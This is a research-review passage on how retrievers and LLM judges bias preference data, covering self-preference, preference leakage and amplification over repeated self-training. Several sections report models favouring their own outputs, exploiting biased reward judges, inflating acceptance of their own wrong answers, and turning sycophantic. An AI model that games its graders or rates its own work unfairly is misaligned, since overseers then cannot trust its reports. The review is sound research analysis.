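Developers usually start from an existing language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and took each text's embedding from the model's internal state at the end of the text. They then trained the model on pairs of a query q and a relevant document d⁺. In simplified form, the training minimises

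loss = −log( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ),

where s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the relevant document and a set of irrelevant ones. The loss falls when the relevant document scores higher than the rest, for whatever reason. A model that already associates a question with its answer can reduce the loss by favouring documents that mention that answer.

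The retriever may also be closely related to the generator and the judge. Qwen3-32B, the verifier in Binary RAR, produced about 150 million training pairs for the Qwen3 retrievers, partly by writing queries for existing documents. A developer could easily build a pipeline in which Qwen3 models write the responses, find the evidence and judge it.

### Testing for a familiar answer

In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether retrievers favour passages containing an answer to which the underlying model assigns a high probability. They took facts from an existing dataset and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type. For the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician, the answers were "India" and "Bulgaria".

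They first measured how strongly each retriever leaned towards the correct answer. To do this, they reattached the part of the original language model that predicts words, gave it a prompt such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and calculated

x = log P(India) − log P(Bulgaria).

They kept only facts for which x was positive and both answers were single tokens, then sampled 1,000 for each of eight retrievers. Each retriever scored two pairs of sentences against the query "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?":

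- **Answer only:** "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". A retriever that ignored the answer would have no consistent preference, so it should pick each about half the time.
- **Answer against relation:** "Mukul Roy died in India" against "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Only the Bulgaria sentence is about citizenship, so a retriever that followed the question should always pick it.

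The table shows how often each retriever gave the higher score to the sentence with the familiar answer, and the correlation between x and the gap in scores.

| Retriever | Answer only: familiar answer | Correlation | Answer against relation: familiar answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 0.21 | 36.6% | 0.19 |
| Spider | 66.9% | 0.29 | 40.6% | 0.22 |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 0.41 | 42.5% | 0.30 |
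| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 0.48 | 39.8% | 0.26 |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 0.29 | 38.2% | 0.13 |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 0.45 | 56.5% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 0.52 | 46.1% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 0.47 | 65.0% | 0.29 |

All 16 correlations are positive, but none is very strong. Even the strongest, 0.52, accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the score gaps, and 0.13 accounts for less than 2%. More strikingly, the largest Qwen3 retriever preferred the sentence about the wrong relation 65% of the time, and 75% of the time in the half of the examples where it leaned most strongly towards the correct answer.

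The bias seems to come largely from the original language model. When Avigad and colleagues calculated x from each model as it was before retrieval training, x still correlated positively with the finished retriever's scores, at 0.13 to 0.60 in the answer-only test and 0.19 to 0.31 in the other test.

In the answer-only test, though, the familiar answer is also the true one, so ranking it higher is hardly a fault. In the other test, the "wrong" relation can be reasonable evidence. For example, a sentence saying that someone wrote in French suggests that French is their native language. The largest Qwen3 retriever chose the wrong relation 65% of the time on average, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, since the rate ranged from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 100% for questions about what kind of thing something is.

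A further test avoided false alternatives by using QAMPARI, a set of questions with several correct answers, and searched a collection of real documents. For each question, the researchers compared a correct answer that the model ranked among its five most likely with correct answers that it ranked below twentieth. Every retriever they tested tended to rank evidence for the familiar answer higher. Well-known answers may have more or clearer pages about them, which could explain some of this, but not the answer-only result, where the two sentences differ in a single word.

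The size of the effect in ordinary searches is still uncertain. The main tests used short sentences made from templates, while a real passage has many other words that affect its score. The researchers also excluded facts for which the model favoured the wrong alternative, so the preference rates don't describe factual questions in general.

### From a ranking to a preference label

Suppose a prompt asks for the most popular programming language, and Python has overtaken Java since the retriever's underlying model was trained. Response A says Java and response B says Python. The collection has five pages naming each language, all equally relevant. To use invented numbers, each page would score 0.80, but the retriever gives the Java pages an extra 0.01 because it favours the familiar answer. If the system passes only the top five pages to the judge, all five will name Java. The cut-off has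 turned a tiny difference in scores into completely one-sided evidence. The judge will probably prefer A, and DPO will then make the outdated answer more likely.

An answer can also lose because it is less popular. If an illness has two equally good treatments, the retriever's top results may all be about the better-known one. FactScore would then penalise a claim about the other treatment, but Binary RAR usually would not.

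This path from the ranking to the label is an inference, because Avigad and colleagues measured rankings, and no study seems to have tested whether the bias carries over into preference data or a trained model. A judge could also notice that the Java pages are old, or search again with the current year in the query. The risk is probably greatest when the generator and the retriever come from the same family, because most of the sampled responses may also give Java as the answer, and the search will seem to confirm them.

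There is separate evidence that training can tie a retriever to a particular period. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the retriever Contriever to favour documents from a chosen year. They scored each version out of 100 on how well it placed the right documents in its top five results.

| Retriever | Questions about 2018 | Questions about 2021 |
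|---|---|---|
| Original Contriever | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Trained to favour 2018 | 38.7 | 11.6 |
| Trained to favour 2021 | 23.2 | 42.9 |

These preferences were deliberate, so the table shows how much damage a bias towards one period can do, not how biased an ordinary retriever is.

### Keyword search

BM25, the word-matching formula that selects passages for Binary RAR, lacks this mechanism because it has no language model inside it. Its score is a sum over the words in the query:

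score = Σ IDF(w) × (k + 1) × f / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + f).

Here f is how often the word w appears in the document, IDF(w) is larger for rarer words, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants.

The query about Mukul Roy contains neither "India" nor "Bulgaria", and the two citizenship sentences are the same length, so BM25 gives them the same score. In the other test, it would normally favour the Bulgaria sentence, because only that sentence shares the word "citizenship" with the query. But BM25 doesn't match synonyms, so a page that calls Roy an Indian national would gain no points for answering the question in different words.

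An answer can still influence BM25 through the query, for instance when a judge searches for a claim taken from one of the responses. The style of the query also matters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, mixed documents written by people with versions reworded by a Llama model. They measured BM25's preference on a scale from −1 (only machine-written text) to 1 (only human-written text). With queries written by people, BM25 favoured human text on all eight datasets. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, this preference weakened on all eight, falling from 0.37 to 0.01 on one set of forum questions and reversing slightly on a few datasets. BM25 favours documents whose words best match the query's, so a judge that writes its own queries may retrieve more machine-written pages.

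### Machine-written evidence

Some dense retrievers favour machine-written text even when people write the queries. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain both human passages and machine-written versions with the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on queries paired with passages marked as relevant favoured the machine-written versions on every dataset. The other eight had mixed preferences.

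Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also traced the preference to training. The table shows how often Contriever ranked the relevant passage first on the NQ320K question set, depending on its further training. MS MARCO is a large collection of web queries and passages that developers commonly use to train retrievers.

| Further training | Human version first | Machine version first |
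|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human-written NQ320K passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2's versions of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The cause is less clear. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to have more predictable wording than the rest, as machine-written text does, so a retriever could learn to use predictability as a shortcut. But predictability barely correlated with retrieval scores (about 0.03 or less). Xion and Nejdl compared human and machine versions directly and found that retrievers scored the more predictable one higher about half the time or less. Predictable wording probably explains little of the preference, if any.

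The preference can be reduced without retraining the retriever. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written passages, then removed that component from every document's embedding. On average across five datasets, this cut the preference by between a third and nine-tenths, depending on the retriever.

In these tests both versions had the same meaning, so choosing the machine-written one wouldn't change a preference label. It could on the open web, where a page written by a model from the generator's family may repeat one of the generator's usual errors. A retriever with this preference is more likely to return such a page as evidence against a correct response. This too is an inference, and it depends on how common these pages are.

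### Social bias in what the search returns

Retrieval can also introduce a social bias that the generator barely shows on its own. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, in *A Dataset Generation Method for Bias Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a collection of 73,817 short biographies, 75% of them about men. They asked 220 questions such as "Name a person known for working as a philosopher", each with two possible answers, one man and one woman, both correct.

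Without documents, a Llama model chose the man 54% of the time. The retriever's top result was about a man 90% of the time, a stronger skew than in the collection it searched. With that result in its input, Llama also chose the man 90% of the time. The prompt included an instruction to answer from the supplied text, which probably increased the effect.

If a pipeline always preferred the retrieval-written answer, this difference would enter the preference data. Under the formula from Curci and colleagues, someone who knew only the gender of the person named in each answer could pick the preferred response about 68% of the time. DPO could then teach the model to name men more often, even though neither answer was more accurate.

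Retrieval can also reduce a model's bias. In a later paper, *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Llama chose the left-leaning one 86% of the time by itself, but only 65% of the time when given a document from a politically balanced collection.

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, found a roughly linear relationship across six language models:

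output bias = s × retriever bias + model bias + error,

where s is how strongly the model responds to the retrieved document. If the error is zero, the output is balanced only when the retriever's bias equals −(model bias)/s. A neutral retriever therefore leaves a biased model biased, while one that leans the opposite way can correct it. With this approach, they used a retriever with 109 million parameters to offset the bias of a Llama model with 405 billion.

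Other evidence suggests that ordinary documents can reduce stereotyping. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave a Llama 3 model passages from Wikipedia or the general web and tested it for ten kinds of social bias. Nine fell, and the overall score dropped from 2.72 to about 2.3. These passages weren't selected for their views on any group, which may explain why the results differ from those of studies that use slanted collections. In an example from *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), a Qwen model correctly answered that a question gave too little information, but switched to a stereotyped answer after the search returned a claim that girls are better at reading and boys at maths.

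The improvement that Parihar and Cheng found disappeared when they asked the model to reason step by step. Its overall bias score then rose from 2.77 without documents to 3.41 or 3.53 with them, depending on the collection. They ran each test only once, but the result matters for preference data because many judges reason about the retrieved documents before they choose a response.

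## Judges that favour their own model family

Even when the documents are balanced, the judge can be biased. If a Qwen model labels preference pairs and leans towards text by Qwen models, its wrong labels will tend to favour Qwen. This is self-preference, and it distorts the data that a model trains on. Even a slight bias matters, because preference training can amplify it. Preference leakage distorts the evaluation after training. A judge related to the model that wrote the training data may score the trained model too highly, as could have happened in RACE-Align, where Gemini models wrote the preferred responses and graded the results. An inflated score can hide any harm that self-preference has done to the model.

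### Telling a better answer from a favoured one

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are good. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus first 69% of the time, so much of that preference was justified. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30% of competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

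To separate bias from quality, the researchers kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. These figures are slightly too high, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If all eight judges were equally biased, this would inflate them by about a seventh.

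GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. The ranks matter more for preference pairs, which depend on which response wins. A gap in ranks shows only that a judge disagrees with the others about its own answers, not that the judge is wrong. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published their results.

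In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to measure how much judges favour their own model family. No judge evaluated its own responses; a related model represented its family instead. The table shows how often each family's responses won in paired comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Family that wrote the response | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Difference in points |
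|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The more obvious calculation, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others, confuses bias with response quality. It makes Qwen look very biased, at 16 points, and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest. Adding human quality labels for 248 of the comparisons didn't reduce the estimated family effect, although the two annotators agreed only moderately.

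The order of the responses was a bigger problem than model family. Judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order was reversed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removes the order effect but may also hide some family preference.

### When the judge is only guessing

A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this on questions where the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and asked the judge to choose again. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability the judge gave its own answer compared with the replacement.

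The table gives results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval.

| Judge's size | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge's choices were close to random. The largest judge made fewer mistakes, but about half of its tendency to choose its own worse answers was specific to answers it had written. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty.

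This may explain why an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how often a judge picked its own responses with how often three unrelated models picked them. The judge's own rate was 41.7 points higher for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points higher for one with 14 billion. Larger judges therefore seemed fairer, but much of the small judge's excess probably came from guessing.

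The 10.4% figure may understate family preference, because the substitute answer could come from another model in the judge's family and benefit from the same bias. Labels that are wrong because the judge was uncertain still add errors to the preference data, even if they don't consistently favour one model.

### Judges that mark themselves down

Some judges seem to prefer other models' answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two other AI judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They measured bias as how often a model chose its own response in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated response when neither was its own. Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself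 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points.

However, that baseline depends on how the judge rates other models' answers, not on how other judges rate the judge's own answers. A model whose style every judge liked would therefore appear to favour itself, and one with an unpopular style would appear not to. This could account for some of the negative results.

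Smaller checks are also mixed:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the writing family fixed, as Awuni and colleagues did. It found that a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8.
- In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), apparent self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and dropped two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.
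- *PADMÉ* (2026) found no systematic self-preference when models judged records of tasks that they had carried out as agents.

So self-preference is common but not universal, and its size depends on the judge, the task and the comparison.

### Familiar text

Judges can favour their own work without recognising it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed each answer's author to the judges, the bias shrank by about 8%. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed that models favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

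Awuni and colleagues found evidence that predictability may contribute to this bias. On average, judges gave each token in a response from their own model family about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other responses. After the researchers accounted for predictability, the estimated family effect fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, since a judge may find a response both predictable and good for the same reason.

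### Preference leakage

A trained model can pick up the style of the model that wrote its data, and a judge that likes that style will then reward it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, distinguish three ways in which the judge and the data's writer can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training of the same model or training on its outputs.
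- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training because instruction-trained versions might already have picked up another model's style. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

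For two trained models, let s be the win rate that a model gets from its related judge, and o the win rate that it gets from the other model's judge. With m = (s + o)/2,

leakage score = average of (s − m)/m over the two trained models.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, each judge gave a higher win rate to the model trained on its own answers. The Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers got 55.1% from GPT-4o and 36.8% from Gemini. The average is 45.95%, so the first term of the leakage score is (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95, or 19.9%. The model trained on Gemini's answers got 63.2% from Gemini and 44.9% from GPT-4o, so the second term is (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05, or 16.9%. The leakage score is the average of the two terms, 18.4%.

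The score can't show which judge is biased, because one could be unbiased while the other causes the whole gap. The effect depended heavily on which models were paired. For the Mistral copies, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Both large scores involve Gemini, which also showed the strongest bias when the researchers compared the judges with human annotators.

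Li and colleagues tested the other relationships only with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, where leakage was already high.

| Judge's relation to the data's writer | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
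| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model already trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral model. Leakage hardly fell, so putting another model between the judge and the data offers little protection.

Leakage also seemed to depend on the training method. It averaged 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% with DPO, and −2.7% when the model only had a few example answers in its prompt. But in the DPO test, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between existing responses. The 5.2% figure therefore applies to pipelines in which a model only labels the data, and may understate leakage in pipelines like RACE-Align, where one model writes every preferred response.

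The judges were poor at identifying the output of models trained on their answers, but a small classifier could tell the three trained models apart 82% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It also rose steadily with the share of training data from the related model, with no safe threshold.

### What reduces the bias

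Using judges from several families prevents one family's preferences from deciding every label. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with a candidate. But even when a mixed panel agrees, as the four legal judges did, its members may all share a bias. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), researchers planted misleading cues, such as appeals to authority, and had a second judge audit the first one's decisions. An auditor from the same family recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy, and the best auditor from another family depended on the type of cue. Because these cues differ from self-preference, the result supports mixed panels only indirectly.

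Simple changes to the instructions do little to reduce this bias. Removing the scoring criteria left the medical judges' bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Asking a judge to reason first had mixed results, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in Qwen models. Asking the judge to choose separately on accuracy, depth, clarity and two other qualities worked better. Yang and colleagues reduced bias this way by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though it fell by 69.9% in LongCat and by much less in the others.

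Rewriting both responses in one style is another option. When Chen and colleagues did this, the excess preference of a Llama 3.1 judge with 8 billion parameters fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Li and colleagues also cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% by removing stylistic features. But in a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing slightly raised GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its outputs, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting the judge's scores using similar cases from a held-out set reduced that bias to 7.3 points, the best result in that test. A developer who tries rewriting could show the judge the rewritten copies and still train on the originals.

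Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed a judge's internal activations instead. They had a small Llama model compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three unrelated models to decide which choices were justified. They then added a fixed vector to Llama's activations while it judged. They derived one version from the average difference between biased and unbiased judgements, and another by direct optimisation. The table shows how many of Llama's original choices the vectors changed when it wasn't told which model wrote each summary, alongside the results of training it with DPO.

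| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Average-difference vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

An ideal remedy would change every choice in the first column and none in the others. The average-difference vector mostly made Llama reject its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. DPO corrected fewer mistakes but did far less harm to good judgements. A written reminder about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified choices.

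### Evidence in the judge's input

Retrieved documents might reduce self-preference by giving the judge something besides style to base its choice on. No published study seems to have tested this directly by having the same judges compare the same pairs with and without documents and measuring the change in self-preference.

The closest test is *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), in which judges had source passages and looked for planted contradictions in answers. They were about as good at catching errors in their own model's answers as in others'. The estimated effect of judging their own model's answers was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group without passages, so it can't show that the evidence removed a bias. A judge may also find it harder to reject a false claim that it learned in training and would make itself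 than to reject a planted one.

Two older studies suggest the same. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference among judges given reference answers, and attributes this to the references. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that models answering questions from retrieved passages preferred a true passage by another writer to a false one of their own. However, answering from a passage is a different task from judging two responses, and a reference answer usually resolves more of the question than a search result does.

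Evidence would probably help most when it contradicts one of the two responses. If both are accurate, the judge still has to choose on style or completeness, and self-preference can still affect that choice. Researchers could test this directly by having a Qwen judge and a Llama judge compare the same pairs of responses, one from each model, with and without documents. If the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's responses by 7 points more than the Llama judge did without documents, but by only 2 points more with them, the documents would have removed 5 points of bias. Researchers would need to report pairs with a factual error separately from pairs without one, because an average could hide bias that the documents did not reduce.

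## Repeated training on a model's own preferences

A judge's bias can cause more harm when training is repeated. If the trained model writes and judges the next set of responses, anything it learned in one round can influence the labels in the next.

### A model that grades its own training data

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) presented the best-known version of this loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. Each later round worked much like the standard pipeline in the FLAME experiment. A separate, fixed model supplied new prompts. The model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt, graded them itself from 0 to 5, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The newly trained model then wrote and graded the responses for the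 next round.

The table shows the model after the initial fine-tuning and after each of two rounds of DPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's response better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is how often the model ranked two responses the same way people did. Natural Questions tests factual recall.

| | Fine-tuned | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
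| Judging accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Natural Questions | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The model became a slightly better judge without new human labels. But its responses more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may explain some of the higher win rate. The model's factual recall also got worse. The researchers instructed it to use "web search knowledge as necessary" when grading but gave it no search tool, so nothing outside the model could correct a false claim.

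Mathematics and logical reasoning also improved little. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the early self-rewarding methods were generally weak in mathematics. FLAME's standard pipeline, which ran for a single round, also made biographies less accurate.

### How a small push adds up

Suppose 20% of a model's responses have some trait, such as an effusive tone, so the odds are 1 to 4, and one round of training raises those odds by half. The result of a second round depends on whether it starts from the newly trained model or from the original.

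| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 20% | 27% | 36% | 46% | 56% | 65% |
| Restarted | 20% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

A very small bias in the judge is enough to produce this. Under the formula for the best possible trained model, with β at 0.1, a reward gap of about 0.04 raises the odds of a response having the trait by half. With that gap, the judge would pick the response with the trait 51% of the time, and people checking a sample of labels would probably miss the bias.

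The penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't prevent the growth if each round uses the latest model as its reference, because the penalty then limits only the change made in that round. In the ideal case, five continued rounds with β at 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.02.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for models that only imitate the winning outputs. As the number of candidates per prompt grows, the result of t rounds of picking winners and retraining on them approaches that of one round of reward training with β = 1/t. With more rounds, eventually only the highest-scoring outputs remain. A single round with K candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so choosing between two responses changes the model more slowly than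 choosing among many. Mixing in original data every round also limits how far the model can drift.

The restarted row in the table assumes that the labels favour the trait equally strongly in every round. If the latest model still writes or judges the responses, the labels may favour it more strongly in later rounds, and a restarted model could end up above 27%.

### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how often traits grow in practice. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They trained models to show one of seven traits:

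- mystical, effusive "bliss";
- superstitious optimism ("lucky");
- hopelessness;
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user;
- cynicism about human nature (misanthropy);
- pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's stock;
- misalignment, in the form of reckless financial advice.

In one training example for the lucky trait, someone complains about lacking time, and the answer begins "Time is merely imagination in costume!"

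In each round, a model wrote new training data and the researchers trained its successor on it. GPT-4o mini scored the trait from 1 to 100 in the answers to 12 questions. If s is that score, a run counts as amplification when

s(model after round j) − s(model first given the trait) ≥ 15 for some round j ≥ 4.

One high score from the fourth round onwards is enough, even if the trait later fades.

The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, document training and DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. In document training, it imitated free-form text that its predecessor had written from neutral opening lines. Both of these methods normally restarted from the original model each round, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the data.

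Under supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or faded, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned it from 24 examples and each later round used 30 or 40, but it almost disappeared by the sixth round when the first model had learned it from 26. The bliss trait stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 examples per round.

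Roe and colleagues then repeated the settings that had produced amplification. When they kept the first model with the trait and changed only the later random choices, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait. When they also retrained that first model, only one of 170 did. In document training, 12 of 270 trials (about 4%) amplified the trait.

Growth also tended to ruin the text. The lucky model ended up writing mostly emojis, which a developer would notice. Sycophancy was more worrying because some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising dangerous plans, such as stopping medication.

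*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) summarises a proof by Ren and others that if a model learns roughly as a Bayesian would, repeated training on its own outputs steadily amplifies its initial biases. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be compatible with the results of Roe and colleagues, who planted new traits and then kept returning to a model without them. A pull towards the original model's tendencies would make such traits fade. The experiments offer less reassurance about biases that the original model already has.

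### When the newer response always wins

DPO, by contrast, strongly amplified the bliss and lucky traits in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment very little. Each round continued training the latest model, using its responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. The text mostly stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter, so a model could become heavily biased and still seem to work.

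When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow. The exception was a run with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round, where the score stopped rising after the second round.

Continuing from the latest model isn't enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also tried continued training on documents with the same Qwen3 model and found none. Imitation copies the latest outputs, whereas DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected ones. As the latest model moves further from the original, the contrast between the chosen and rejected outputs in each pair can grow.

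The comparison between continued and restarted DPO doesn't hold the amount of training constant. After five rounds of 120 pairs, a continued model has trained on 600 pairs and a restarted one on only 120. The restarted run with 600 pairs per round suggests that the amount of training doesn't explain the whole difference, but that run covers only one trait. The restarted models also had little to amplify, because the first round of DPO barely raised the trait scores.

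More importantly for preference data, no judge chose between the responses. The newer model's response always won, as if users consistently preferred the latest version, and no one checked either response against retrieved evidence. The experiment shows what DPO does when labels consistently favour a trait, but not how often a real judge would produce such labels. A judge that disliked effusive answers would push the model away from them.

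### When the model really is the judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model on its own judgements. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged which of its answers were correct, and was trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. The answer format left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Before training, the model accepted 72% of its answers, although only 21% were correct. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct.

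In a control run that used the known answers as labels instead, the acceptance rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points. So the self-supplied labels caused the inflation, not DPO itself.

The wrong answers also became harder for other models to detect. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, required to be unanimous, accepted 44% of them before training and 55% after the first round. Adding judges from other model families therefore gives limited protection once a model has learned to write errors that look right.

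Zhou shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. If a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

If a model is right 84% of the time, a judge can overestimate its accuracy by at most 16 points. When the model could reason before answering, it reached about 84% accuracy, and the judge overestimated this by 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated the model's accuracy.

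The most useful finding for judges is that they accept far fewer wrong answers when they commit to their own answer first. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it saw an answer and had to recompute it, but 1.2% when it had to commit first, even with the other answer still in view. Retrieval could have a similar effect if the judge searches from the question and writes down what the documents support before it considers the responses. Without documents, committing first won't catch an error that the judge would also make.

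A few trusted labels may also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but then its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Even with a fixed judge, collecting new responses each round can make a bias worse. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared one round of DPO with several rounds in which the latest model wrote new responses, using the same number of reward-model scores in both cases. Several rounds amplified formatting biases more because the model kept producing responses that exploited the reward model.

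But a biased judge doesn't always produce a biased model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave judges a bias towards certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. The trained models exploited the word and self-praise biases on both datasets, but didn't exploit the tone bias on one dataset or the format bias on the other.

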